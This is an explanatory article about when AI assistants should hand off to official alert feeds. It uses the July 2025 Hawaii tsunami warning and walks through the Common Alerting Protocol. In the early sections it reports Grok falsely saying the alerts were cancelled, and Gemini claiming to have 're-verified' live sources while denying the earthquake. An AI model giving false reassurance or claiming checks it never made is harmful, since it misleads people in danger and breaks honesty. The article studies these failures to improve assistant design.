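# When AI assistants should hand off to official structured data feeds

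## What it means to hand off to an official feed

A generative assistant is a chat or voice product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, in which a language model composes the reply. People ask these assistants whether a tsunami warning is in force, what a drug label lists or how much an agency spent last year. Public bodies already publish the answers to these and many other questions as machine-readable records. A structured feed is a stream of such records, with named fields that the publisher updates as the facts change. In a handoff, the assistant shows the user the official record or sends the user to it instead of composing its own answer. A deferral policy is the rule for when to do this. A good policy is hard to write because an assistant that hands off every question does little more than list links.

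### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

At 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time on 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Honolulu, part of the US National Weather Service, issues tsunami alerts for Hawaii. Its alerts have different levels, which KQED explains. A watch means a tsunami may reach the area and people should prepare to act. An advisory means strong currents or dangerous waves for people close to the water. A warning usually means people should move inland or to high ground.

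The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's (2025) messages to Hawaii's emergency managers give the official status at every point of the evening. *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, by the center's director, McCreery, adds the waves' arrival and the final cancellation.

| Hawaii time | Official status in Hawaii |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | Tsunami watch, while the center investigates |
| 2:43 p.m. | Tsunami warning for the whole state, with the first wave due at 7:17 p.m. |
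| 3:51, 5:10 and 6:39 p.m. | Warning continues |
| About 7:10 p.m. | Warning continues; first waves arrive |
| 8:00, 8:25 and 9:27 p.m. | Warning continues; waves now striking the islands |
| 10:38 p.m. | Advisory replaces the warning |
| 8:58 a.m., 30 July | Advisory ends |

The warning stood for just under eight hours. The highest gauge reading, at Kahului on Maui, was 1.74 metres above normal sea level.

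During the emergency, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the authorities had cancelled the alerts (Beaty, 2025, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*). This was a false reassurance, a reply that denies a hazard while an official alert is in force. (The opposite error, raising a hazard when no official alert exists, is a false alarm.) Someone on a Hawaiian beach who believed a false reassurance at six o'clock would have had a little over an hour before the first wave.

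A stranger case comes from a forum thread, *I'm in an argument with my A.I. engine about the tsunami warning*. A subscriber to Google's Gemini followed its advice to consult tsunami.gov, the official US site, and found the alert there. Gemini replied that the alert was probably a test. It then claimed to have "re-verified" with live government sources and quoted a banner from tsunami.gov saying that no warnings were in effect anywhere. Pressed further, it called the earthquake a hoax. When the same person opened Gemini in another browser under another account, that session described the earthquake correctly. After about an hour the first session admitted it was wrong, but when asked why, it went back to denying the earthquake. This is one person's account and can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it does show that two sessions of one product could give opposite answers to a question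 with a single official answer.

Beaty's larger complaint is that in an emergency, an eventual correction is too late. Engagement with a viral post can fall by half in under two hours, which is less time than most fact-checking takes. A private chat is arguably worse than a public post in this respect, because no moderator or other user can see the reply and object to it.

### How an assistant arrives at an answer

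A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text that its developers collect up to some date, called the training cutoff. The model has no information about later events until its developers train it again. Retraining takes months, so it can't keep a model up to date on tsunami warnings, which last for hours.

When such a model is asked about tonight and has only its training to go on, it has no fact to recall, so it gives the reply that its training makes most plausible. On nearly every evening of the year no tsunami warning is in force in Hawaii, so "there is no warning" is a very plausible reply, but it is wrong whenever a warning is in force, which is when the question matters. Gemini's side of the argument fits this pattern. It reasoned correctly that an 8.8 earthquake would lead the news everywhere,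 but it was wrong that no such news existed. A more capable model would reason better and might report that the information was missing, but it still could not supply it.

Web search fills part of the gap. The assistant's software runs a query and copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and the model writes its reply from that text. Basing an answer on retrieved evidence is called grounding. A grounded answer can be current, but it can also rest on the wrong page. On 19 July, ten days before the great earthquake, a smaller one struck off the same coast, and the center put Hawaii under a tsunami watch that evening too. Maui Now (2025) covered it in a running article that ended with the final message for the event. A page like that matches a search for "Kamchatka earthquake Hawaii tsunami" fairly well. Nobody has shown that confusing the two events caused any of the errors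 of 29 July, but a model that works from search results has to tell such similar events apart by reading prose.

An answer about an alert can be wrong because of place as well as time. According to McCreery's timeline, the center downgraded Hawaii from a warning to an advisory at 10:38 p.m. and cancelled the advisory for Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands 74 seconds later. Hawaii's advisory stayed in effect for the rest of the night, so "the tsunami advisory is over" would have been the wrong answer for someone in Honolulu, even though it was true in Guam.

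A structured feed has separate fields for the type of alert, the area and the time. The Common Alerting Protocol is an international standard for such fields in emergency alerts. Software reads a feed through an application programming interface (API), an agreed way for one program to request data from another. A program might request all active alerts in Hawaii and get back a list of records, each with its issuer and time of issue. To use the feed, a language model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the inputs, here perhaps "active alerts" and "Hawaii". The software around the model then calls the API and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol give assistants a common way to discover and call many such tools.

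Making a tool call is different from writing that one was made. A model can generate the sentence "I have just checked the official site" whether or not any software fetched anything. In the Gemini thread, the app may have retrieved an old copy of tsunami.gov or nothing. The user could not tell which, but the company that runs an assistant can find out from its logs.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant that gets a question with an official answer has four options. It can compose from memory, using only what the model learned in training. It can compose from fetched data, writing its own answer from a page or record it retrieves. It can display the record unchanged, with the issuer's name and the time of issue. Or it can route the user to a website, map or telephone number that the responsible body runs. Displaying and routing are handoffs. In both kinds of composing, the model writes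 the final wording, however good the data is.

Suppose someone on Kauai asks at 10:45 p.m. on 29 July, "Is my street under an evacuation order?" The tsunami center had replaced its warning with an advisory seven minutes earlier, but that doesn't settle the question because the counties run the evacuations. Honolulu told its evacuees at 10:51 that they could go home. Maui lifted its evacuations at 11:05, according to Maui Now (2025). Kauai didn't give the all clear for its coastal evacuation zones until 11:15, according to the County of Kaua‘i's *Tsunami Advisory cancelled for the State of Hawai'i*. In its statewide notice the next day, *All Clear* (2025), the Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency still asked residents to follow any directives from their county.

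An assistant working from memory can honestly explain only what an evacuation zone is and who orders an evacuation, and say that it cannot tell whether an order is in force. If it tries to say whether a street on Kauai is under an order anyway, it will tend to answer "no", because on most nights no street there is.

Composing an answer from fetched data can give the best result of the four or a dangerous one. With the county's current notice, its evacuation zone map and the user's address, the assistant could reply that the street is inside a zone and that the county has not yet given the all clear. No single official page would say this so directly. But an assistant that fetched only the tsunami center's latest message would find an advisory, and it might tell the user that the danger had eased and they could go home, half an hour before the county gave the all clear. Every fact it fetched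 would be correct, but the model would have wrongly inferred from the tsunami center's alert that the county had lifted its order.

If the assistant displays the record, the user sees what the authority wrote and when. For example, the Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *Tsunami Warning downgraded to Advisory* (2025) carries the department's name and a time of issue to the minute, and it says plainly that people who evacuated may return home. But the notice isn't tailored to the person asking, so readers have to know whether it covers their island and whether their street is in an evacuation zone. If our Kauai resident had been shown Honolulu's notice by mistake, they would have set off for home 24 minutes early, even though the notice was accurate.

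Routing requires the least of the assistant. It suits cases where the assistant does not know the user's location or no feed has street-level detail. Officials also use routing. In its messages for the wider Pacific that day, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) directed readers in Hawaii and Guam to the separate messages for those places, and told readers in California, Oregon, Washington, British Columbia and Alaska to use only messages from its sister center, the US National Tsunami Warning Center. Routing takes the user time and effort when they may have little of either to spare, and they may not follow the link.

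### What a composed answer gains and what a record keeps

A composed answer is fluent and fits the question, because the assistant can tailor it to the user's address, language and level of knowledge and leave out everything else. Handing off gives up these advantages in exchange for a record that is exact and dated, with an issuer who is accountable for it.

An assistant's fluency is useful here because official alerts are often hard to read. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that emergency managers tend to write in jargon that outsiders may not understand. The tsunami center wrote its bulletins of 29 July for emergency managers, all in capital letters and with tables of wave amplitudes from deep-ocean sensors. An assistant that turned one into two clear sentences would help the public. But Bittle also describes a county emergency manager in Alabama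 who, after Hurricane Isaias came ashore in October 2026, used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. The chatbot produced the graphic the manager had asked for, but the meteorology was wrong. Readers can't tell from an answer's fluency whether it is accurate.

The accuracy of composed answers depends heavily on the question. An analysis by the start-up Oumi for The New York Times found that Google's AI Overviews, the composed summaries above its search results, were accurate about 90% of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). That figure is an average over many kinds of question, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on facts that changed an hour ago. In August 2026, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several chatbots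 gave them misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published its corrections. Errors also occur on routine questions. The AI Incident Database's *Google AI Overviews* page lists an Idaho hunter who reportedly received a citation for hunting a day early after relying on an AI search result that misstated the state's rules. States publish the exact opening dates of hunting seasons.

Composing an answer and putting a link to the official source underneath does not amount to a handoff. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people who saw a Google AI summary were about half as likely to click on a search result, and a quarter ended their browsing session at the summary. The study covered ordinary searches, and people may well behave differently when a tsunami is approaching, but a designer should still assume that many users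 will read only the composed answer.

An exact official message can still be wrong. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued that poorly aligned official communication, not big waves, overwhelmed the islands on 29 July. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that people on the Washington coast fled after a false siren in late 2026. The public at least knew whose siren it was, and the state agency accepted the blame and promised to review its decisions.

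<!-- Note to editor: this section does not use The Star's reprint (S8). The tool refused the SFGATE original as "not to be used", and I saw no decision from you on keeping the reprint. Three items in the brief rest on that report alone and are therefore missing: Grok's correct answer minutes after a wrong one, the errors in Google's AI Overviews that evening, and Google's statement about its dedicated alert feature. If you clear the source, they belong directly after the paragraph on Grok. -->

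## How an official alert is encoded: the Common Alerting Protocol

If the issuer puts a warning into fields that software can read, a program can check whether the warning covers a given address without using a language model. The standard set of fields for emergencies is the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). Drug labels, spending records and other official data have their own formats.

CAP grew out of a US government report of November 2000, which called for one standard way to relay every kind of hazard warning. More than 130 emergency managers and technologists began designing it the next year, and in 2004 OASIS, a consortium that publishes data standards, adopted version 1.0. The current version is OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes a technically equivalent text, *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)*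 (2014).

### Four nested blocks

A CAP message is a text file in XML, a notation that wraps each value in a named tag. The outermost block, `alert`, identifies the message and its sender, and includes codes for how receivers should handle the message. It also contains one or more `info` blocks, which describe the hazard and the recommended action. Each `info` block can contain `area` blocks for the places it covers and `resource` blocks that link to files such as maps or recordings.

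Here is a flash flood warning for an invented place, Alder Creek, from an invented weather office:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>ALDER-FF-1</identifier>
  <sender>alerts@weather.example</sender>
  <sent>2026-08-14T16:10:00-06:00</sent>
  <status>Actual</status>
  <msgType>Alert</msgType>
  <source>Duty forecaster</source>
  <scope>Public</scope>
  <info>
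    <category>Met</category>
    <event>Flash Flood Warning</event>
    <responseType>Avoid</responseType>
    <urgency>Immediate</urgency>
    <severity>Severe</severity>
    <certainty>Likely</certainty>
    <eventCode>
      <valueName>SAME</valueName>
      <value>FFW</value>
    </eventCode>
    <expires>2026-08-14T17:45:00-06:00</expires>
    <senderName>Alder Weather Office</senderName>
    <instruction>Stay away from the creek. Do not drive
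      through water.</instruction>
    <parameter>
      <valueName>eventEndingTime</valueName>
      <value>2026-08-14T19:00:00-06:00</value>
    </parameter>
    <area>
      <areaDesc>Alder Creek and the hills to its north</areaDesc>
      <polygon>39.00,-105.30 39.00,-105.10 39.10,-105.10
        39.20,-105.20 39.10,-105.30 39.00,-105.30</polygon>
    </area>
  </info>
</alert>
```

FFW is the code for a flash flood warning in SAME, an older US coding scheme. A `parameter` holds any information that CAP has no field for, here the time when the office expects the flooding to end. The office could add a `resource` block with a map of flooded roads, but OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013) advises issuers to keep essential information out of such files because receivers have to fetch them separately.

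An issuer can write one `info` block per language. If a block has no language code, software must assume US English. One sample message in the standard is a child abduction alert with an English block and a Spanish one. Both blocks have the same urgency, severity and certainty codes, but the Spanish text mistranslates the child's "red shorts" as *cortocircuitos rojos* (red electrical short circuits). Much of an alert is still free text, and the coded fields don't protect it from errors like this.

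### What the codes mean

Every message must have a status and a message type.

| `status` | `msgType` |
|---|---|
| Actual: all targeted recipients should act on it | Alert: first information about an event |
| Exercise: only for designated exercise participants | Update: replaces the earlier messages it lists |
| System: for the alert network's internal functions | Cancel: cancels the earlier messages it lists |
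| Test: technical test, which all recipients disregard | Ack: acknowledges the messages it lists |
| Draft: not for action in its current form | Error: rejects the messages it lists |

Every `info` block must grade the hazard on three scales.

| `urgency` | `severity` | `certainty` |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: act immediately | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: has occurred or is ongoing |
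| Expected: act soon, within the next hour | Severe: significant threat | Likely: probability above about 50% |
| Future: act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat | Possible: probability of about 50% or less |
| Past: no further action required | Minor: minimal to no known threat | Unlikely: probability near zero |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An optional `responseType` code gives the recommended action. The issuer can choose Shelter, Evacuate, Prepare, Execute (carry out a pre-planned activity), Avoid, Monitor (follow the information sources), AllClear (the event is no longer a threat) or None. A ninth code, Assess, means the recipient should evaluate the information, but OASIS advises against using it in public warnings.

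These scales are coarse. "Likely" covers everything from just over even odds to near certainty, so an assistant that turned it into "an 80% chance" would be making the number up. The definition of Moderate severity, a "possible threat", includes likelihood, which `certainty` is supposed to measure. OASIS points out that software should not treat "Unknown" as "minimal". Otherwise, a flood with extreme severity and unknown certainty will look less dangerous than it is. OASIS also notes that "advisory", "watch" and "warning" do not match fixed values on the three scales from one hazard to the next, so a program can't infer the severity code of a tsunami advisory from the word "advisory".

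### Alert, Update and Cancel

In this example, there are three places near Alder Creek: a house by the water at 39.05,-105.20, a campsite in the hills at 39.15,-105.22, and a farm a few kilometres west of the campsite at 39.15,-105.28. The first warning, at 4:10 p.m., covers the house and the campsite.

By 5:25 p.m. the creek has burst its banks, but the rain has stopped in the hills. The weather office can't edit its first message, because other systems have already copied it. It sends an Update, whose `references` field contains this:

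`alerts@weather.example,ALDER-FF-1,2026-08-14T16:10:00-06:00`

The Update lists the first message by its sender, identifier and sending time. It supersedes every message on its list, so the first warning is no longer in force from 5:25 p.m., 20 minutes before it was due to expire. The water then falls faster than the office expected, and the office sends a Cancel at 6:10 p.m.

| Sent | Identifier | Type | Certainty | Expires | Expected end of flooding | Earlier messages listed |
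|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | ALDER-FF-1 | Alert | Likely | 5:45 p.m. | 7:00 p.m. | None |
| 5:25 p.m. | ALDER-FF-2 | Update | Observed | 7:00 p.m. | 8:30 p.m. | ALDER-FF-1 |
| 6:10 p.m. | ALDER-FF-3 | Cancel | | | | ALDER-FF-1 and ALDER-FF-2 |

The blank cells are valid because OASIS allows a Cancel message to consist of the `alert` block alone, with no hazard, area or text. Such a message contains only the list of messages to withdraw.

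A program that ignores `references` will raise false alarms. At 5:30 p.m. it still warns the campsite, and it keeps warning the house until 7:00 p.m., 50 minutes after the Cancel. A program that looks only for messages of type Alert will miss a real warning, which is worse. The first message expires at 5:45 p.m., and from then until the Cancel the program finds no warning for the house beside the flooding creek.

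Issuers fill in the list differently. The National Weather Service cites every earlier message in a series, except for Flood Warnings, which can run for so long that it cites only the previous message. A program that receives a Flood Warning has to trace the series back one message at a time. Delayed or lost messages can make this impossible, so the agency has a separate parameter, `expiredReferences`, for earlier messages that have already expired. The National Weather Service's *CAP Documentation* gives the format. A parameter must be inside an `info` block, and the Alder office's Cancel has no `info` block, so it lists both earlier messages under `references`.

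An Update can also end a warning for some places and continue it for others. Environment Canada, the Canadian weather agency, uses one `info` block for the area still at risk and a second, with the response type AllClear, for the area where the danger has passed. Suppose the Alder office does the same for the creek and the hills. The campsite is then in an area covered by a current, genuine message, but the block for that area contains an all clear.

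### Testing whether a point is inside the polygon

The polygon is a list of corners, each a latitude followed by a longitude, and the last corner must repeat the first to close the shape. To test whether a point is inside, a program can draw a line due east from it and count how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

Take a point at latitude φ and longitude λ, and a side that runs from (φ₁, λ₁) to (φ₂, λ₂). The side can cross the line only if one of its ends is north of φ and the other isn't. If so, it meets the point's latitude at longitude

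λ* = λ₁ + (φ − φ₁) / (φ₂ − φ₁) × (λ₂ − λ₁)

and it counts as a crossing if λ* is greater than λ, meaning further east.

The campsite and the farm are both at latitude 39.15, which only the two sloping northern sides of the first warning's polygon cross. The eastern side runs from 39.10,-105.10 to 39.20,-105.20, so it crosses that latitude at longitude −105.10 + 0.5 × (−0.10) = −105.15. The same calculation puts the western side's crossing at −105.25. The campsite, at −105.22, has one crossing to its east, so it is inside the polygon. The farm, at −105.28, has two, so it is outside, although it is in the hills north of Alder Creek and a reader of the text description might well have included it.

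The arithmetic is simple, but it can give wrong answers if a program misreads the coordinates. CAP puts latitude first, while the National Weather Service's online service returns polygons longitude first by default, as the examples in *NWS Watch, Warning, and Advisory Geolocation* show. If a program mixes up the two orders at Alder Creek, no side of the polygon crosses the line, and the program reports every point as "outside" with no error message. The agency has also had to correct software that decoded polygons for Guam without placing them in the Eastern Hemisphere.

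An area can also be a circle, with a radius in kilometres. The sample earthquake report in the standard has a radius of zero, which marks the epicentre, so a strict test of whether a user is inside the circle would exclude almost everyone who felt the shaking. Polygon edges are also approximate. OASIS suggests that fewer than 20 corners are usually enough, and Canadian issuers deliberately draw their boundaries wide. If a user is just outside the line, an assistant would do better to show the map than to tell them they are unaffected. If the assistant knows only the user's town, testing the town's centre will not show whether every resident is inside the area.

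### Checking that an alert is live

A consumer, meaning any software that receives CAP messages, must check every `info` block of every message in the feed against the conditions below. It should treat an alert as live for a user only if all of them are true.

1. The message's `status` is Actual.
2. Its `scope` is Public, and its `restriction` field is empty.
3. Its `msgType` is Alert or Update, and no valid Update or Cancel lists it among the messages it replaces, whether under `references` or `expiredReferences`.
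4. The current time is at or after `effective`, or after `sent` if there is no `effective` time, and before `expires`.
5. The user's location is inside at least one of the block's areas.
6. The block is not an all clear: its `responseType` is not AllClear and its `urgency` is not Past.

The first condition guards against people or software mistaking test messages for real ones. It should also apply to condition 3, so that a Cancel with the status Test cannot withdraw a real warning. A Cancel from a different sender should not withdraw one either, unless the consumer knows that the sender has the authority to issue it. The consumer also has to store every list of references it receives, because a Cancel may arrive before the message it cancels.

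Condition 4 uses `effective`, when the information takes effect, rather than `onset`, when the hazard is expected to begin, because a warning about a flood due in an hour is already active. All times include their offset from Coordinated Universal Time, so the program has to convert them to a common time zone before comparing them.

At 5:30 p.m., ALDER-FF-1 fails condition 3 everywhere because the Update has replaced it. The Update's main block passes for the house. The campsite falls only in the second block, which fails condition 6, and the farm fails condition 5 throughout. These checks are ordinary code that returns the same result for the same messages, time and place, and a language model has no useful role in them.

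The check needs a third possible result, "undetermined", besides "live" and "not live". Many CAP fields can be empty, and OASIS requires software to check for this wherever it matters. If a message describes its area only in text, with no polygon, circle or area code, the program can't run condition 5. It should then return "undetermined", because "not live" would falsely reassure the user when the data is missing.

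### Where the standard leaves gaps

The most awkward gap is that the `expires` field is optional. If it is missing, OASIS lets each recipient decide when the message stops being in effect. One assistant might drop such an alert after an hour and another after a day, and both would comply with the standard. Waiting for a Cancel message works only if the issuer sends one and no network fault loses it. The user's guide to OASIS's *Event Terms List*, which OASIS released for public review in October 2025, recommends that issuers always include an expiry time. Countries can also tighten the standard through a profile, a set of extra rules for their own alerts. An early OASIS draft of a US profile made `expires` mandatory.

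Even when the `expires` field is present, people interpret it differently. The National Weather Service told OASIS in *NWS items for CAP-SC* that the field marks when the information goes stale. The hazard may last longer, so the agency added the `eventEndingTime` parameter to show when the hazard ends. It omits this parameter from open-ended alerts, including those for tsunamis. The agency acknowledged in *NOAA/NWS interpretation of &lt;effective&gt; and &lt;expires&gt;* that its reading might not match Australia's profile.

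At Alder Creek, if the 5:25 p.m. Update never arrives, a consumer at 5:50 p.m. has only one message, which expired five minutes ago, about a flood that the office expected to last until 7:00 p.m. The creek is still in flood, so the consumer should treat its information as out of date rather than treat the danger as over. Issuers can reduce the risk of this mistake by setting each message to expire a little later than the next planned update. OASIS gives the example of an agency that updates its flood gauges every 30 minutes and sets its messages to expire after 45 minutes or more.

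Event names are also inconsistent, because the `event` field is free text. Issuers differ on whether it should name the hazard ("severe thunderstorm") or the alert ("severe thunderstorm warning"), and one may write "tropical storm" where another writes "tropical cyclone". OASIS now maintains a shared list of event terms and codes, and advises consumers to filter on `eventCode` and `category` because an issuer may change its display names without notice. The code "other" means the issuer looked for a match on the list and found none. The list helps only if issuers adopt it, and `eventCode` is optional too.

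Parameters are even less standardized, because each issuer defines its own. The National Weather Service's documentation lists a field called `maxWindGust`, but the example underneath uses `windGust`. A program based on the example would search for the wrong name and find nothing.

OASIS also makes digital signatures optional. A signature lets a receiver verify who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. Software that can't verify a message's signature must still process the message, though it should tell the user that verification failed. In practice, much of the security has to come from the channel that delivers the alert. In June 2026 the FCC, the US communications regulator, adopted rules to guard against hijacking of the Emergency Alert System. They require broadcasters and other participants to use strong passwords, install security patches promptly and put their equipment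 behind a firewall or something comparable.

### How alerts reach software in the United States

In the United States, official alerts pass through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes it as a gateway for official bodies. An authority writes its alert in commercial software, which sends it to IPAWS as a CAP message (FEMA, *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*). As of 2025, more than 1,800 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities use the system (FEMA, *IPAWS Alerting Authorities*). Its three main outlets are the Emergency Alert System, phone alerts and the government's weather radio (Congressional Research Service, *The Emergency Alert System*).

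Software developers can also use IPAWS through FEMA's *IPAWS All-Hazards Information Feed*, which is free, but a company must first sign an agreement with FEMA. The National Weather Service's API is easier to start with because it is free and the agency asks only that each program identify itself. The API offers alerts in several formats, including the original CAP, and keeps alerts from the past seven days. The agency recommends checking for new alerts no more than once every 30 seconds, so a program that polls can always be slightly behind. Satellite and internet services that push each message to users cost more, but in a trial lasting several months they typically delivered alerts within 45 seconds of their creation.

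An assistant that has to cover every hazard needs both the National Weather Service's feed and IPAWS. The National Weather Service's feed leaves out many non-weather emergencies, for which the agency refers developers to IPAWS. But some local emergency managers can't post to IPAWS and rely on the National Weather Service to issue their messages, which appear in the agency's feed.

The alerts a program receives also depend on whether it requests them by forecast zone, county or point. The National Weather Service issues flash flood and tornado warnings by county, with a polygon, and issues alerts for snowstorms, heat and fire weather by forecast zone, with no polygon in the API's data. Its staff explain that a request for a forecast zone returns none of the county-based warnings, so a program that asked for the zone around Alder Creek would miss the flash flood warning. A request for the county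 returns both kinds, and a request for a latitude and longitude returns whatever is active at that point. The "active" list includes alerts that will take effect soon, so the program still has to check the times. Cancellations may also need attention, because one user told the National Weather Service (2023) at a webinar that early cancellations were not appearing in the API. Staff asked for examples, and the public record does not show whether there was a fault.

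Phone alerts are the most familiar way to receive a warning, but they contain the least information. The National Weather Service writes one version of up to 90 characters and another of up to 360. For Alder Creek, the short one might read, "Flash Flood Warning in this area until 7:00 PM. Avoid Alder Creek crossings." That text is 76 characters long and has no date, identifier or polygon. By 5:25 p.m. it is out of date, because the Update has moved the expected end of the flooding to 8:30 p.m.

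An alert can be in effect even when a phone hasn't received one. The National Weather Service reserves phone alerts for the most critical cases and often uses a CAP parameter to block phone delivery, but it never blocks the public feed.

From June 2028, participating US wireless companies must support pre-written alert templates in 13 languages, according to APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts*. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) proposes changes meant to make both alert systems more resilient and flexible and to improve geographic accuracy. Public comment on the proposals closed in September 2026.

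### The international register and the spread of CAP

Someone who receives a CAP message from an unfamiliar country needs to know whether the sender is official. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, keeps a Register of Alerting Authorities for this purpose. The register has at least one record for each of WMO's 193 members, according to WMO (2024). Each official issuer gets a unique designator to put in its messages. WMO checks incoming messages against the register before displaying them on its Severe Weather Information Centre, a public website with warnings from more than 130 members.

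CAP is still only a recommended practice in WMO's regulations. In a letter of 3 August 2026, WMO (2026) asked its members to use CAP routinely where feasible, to appoint editors for their entries in the register, and to update those entries.

Far more weather services can produce CAP alerts than regularly do. WMO's *Early Warnings for All* (2025) gives both figures as of June 2025.

| Region | Able to issue CAP alerts | Consistently share them through WMO's site | Share none there |
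|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85% | 6% | 45% |
| Asia | 41% | 29% | 50% |
| South America | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 45% | 27% | 50% |
| South-West Pacific | 23% | 14% | 72% |
| Europe | 82% | 74% | 22% |
| World | 63% | 34% | 43% |

A service might publish CAP alerts on its own website without sharing them through WMO, so the second column may understate use. Even so, the gap in Africa is large. WMO has trained many African services and given them a free tool for writing CAP messages. WMO's *The Common Alerting Protocol, Milestones of Early Warnings for All* (2025) reports that the 18 countries that had begun to issue alerts with the tool went from a total of 22 alerts in 2023 to 456 in 2024, or about 25 per country that year. By comparison, UNDRR's *Common Alerting Protocol as cornerstone for digital MHEWS* reports that the Red Cross and Red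 Crescent's Alert Hub collects roughly 5 million CAP alerts worldwide every quarter.

WMO's *Monitoring* reports that the number of members that regularly issue CAP alerts has grown by 26% since 2021. A service that starts publishing can reach the public quickly because large platforms already read the format. For example, alerts that Guinea-Bissau's weather service posts on its new website now pass automatically to Google Public Alerts.

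## What is lost when official data is retold in free text

An assistant that has fetched the right official record can still misstate the facts if its language model presents the record in its own words. The errors are hard to notice because the reply reads well and much of it is true.

### A fluent summary of the Alder Creek warning

At 5:30 p.m., five minutes after the Alder Weather Office sent its Update, the creek is over its banks. The office expects flooding there until 8:30 p.m., and the hills to the north have an all clear. Suppose the Update repeats the first message's instruction, "Stay away from the creek. Do not drive through water." Suppose also that the county sheriff has closed Creek Road and announced this in a separate notice. A resident asks an assistant what is happening. The assistant has both of the office's messages and the sheriff's notice, and it replies:

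> The Alder Weather Office has issued a flash flood warning and closed Creek Road. Heavy rain could cause flooding around Alder Creek and in the hills to its north until 7:00 p.m. Be careful near the creek, and avoid driving through deep water.

Most readers would find nothing odd in this reply, but it contains seven errors.

| Wording in the reply | Official position at 5:30 p.m. | Error |
|---|---|---|
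| The weather office "closed Creek Road" | The sheriff closed it | Two issuers merged |
| "could cause flooding" | Certainty is Observed | Probability lowered |
| "around Alder Creek" | A polygon with exact corners | Area widened |
| "and in the hills to its north" | All clear for the hills | Update blended with the message it replaced |
| "until 7:00 p.m." | Flooding expected until 8:30 p.m. | Time taken from the wrong field or message |
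| "Be careful near the creek" | "Stay away from the creek" | Instruction weakened |
| "avoid driving through deep water" | "Do not drive through water" | Condition added |

The wrong time would be the hardest of these to catch, because someone checking the reply against either of the office's messages would find 7:00 p.m. there. In the first message it is when the flooding is expected to end, and in the Update it is when the information expires. The resident will take it as the end of the danger, which is an hour and a half too early according to the office's latest forecast.

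If an assistant's summary merges the weather office's warning with the sheriff's road closure, a resident may think the weather office issued both. When that office cancels its warning at 6:10 p.m., the resident will assume that the road has reopened, even though only the sheriff can reopen it.

Other summaries of the same warning could go wrong in other ways. At 4:10 p.m., "a flood warning along Alder Creek" would have left out the campsite in the hills, which was inside the polygon. "Extreme flooding" would have raised the severity by a grade, because CAP ranks Extreme above Severe even though the two words are close in ordinary English. If the reply had no issue or expiry time, a neighbour who got a screenshot of it the next morning couldn't tell that it was old.

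A model can also introduce an error when it converts a time for the reader. The Update gives the expected end of the flooding as `2026-08-14T20:30:00-06:00`. This means 8:30 p.m. local time, and `-06:00` is the offset from Coordinated Universal Time. If the model subtracts six hours from the local time, it gets 2:30 p.m. and tells the resident that the flood ended three hours ago.

### How often assistants make these errors

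Several large tests have checked answers about news, research and government guidance for these kinds of errors. Models receive information on those subjects mostly as prose, so the error rates don't apply directly to coded alerts.

In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with the BBC in 18 countries and 14 languages. Twenty-two broadcasters put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists reviewed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them (EBU and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

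That figure overstates the errors of retelling, because the most common fault was sourcing, at 31%. Sourcing faults included missing links and links that did not support the claim, and Gemini did far worse on them than the other three assistants. Accuracy matters more here, and 20% of the answers had a significant accuracy problem, with little difference between the assistants. The journalists were checking retellings of their own employers' work, so they knew the material well but also had a stake in the result.

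Assistants had a lot of trouble with facts that had changed recently. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, as the reply at Alder Creek combined two messages. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

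Assistants made mistakes even when they quoted sources directly. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity quoted the European Parliament as saying that the criteria for joining the EU "remain unmet", but Parliament had written that they "are not up for negotiation". ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited had the right name. An assistant quoting an evacuation instruction could make the same mistakes.

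Small changes in wording also changed the meaning of legal rules. Gemini wrote that a change in UK law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the ban was on selling and supplying them. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

The assistants had been improving. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026. By then the figure came from tests of models at least a year old, so it is weak evidence about current error rates.

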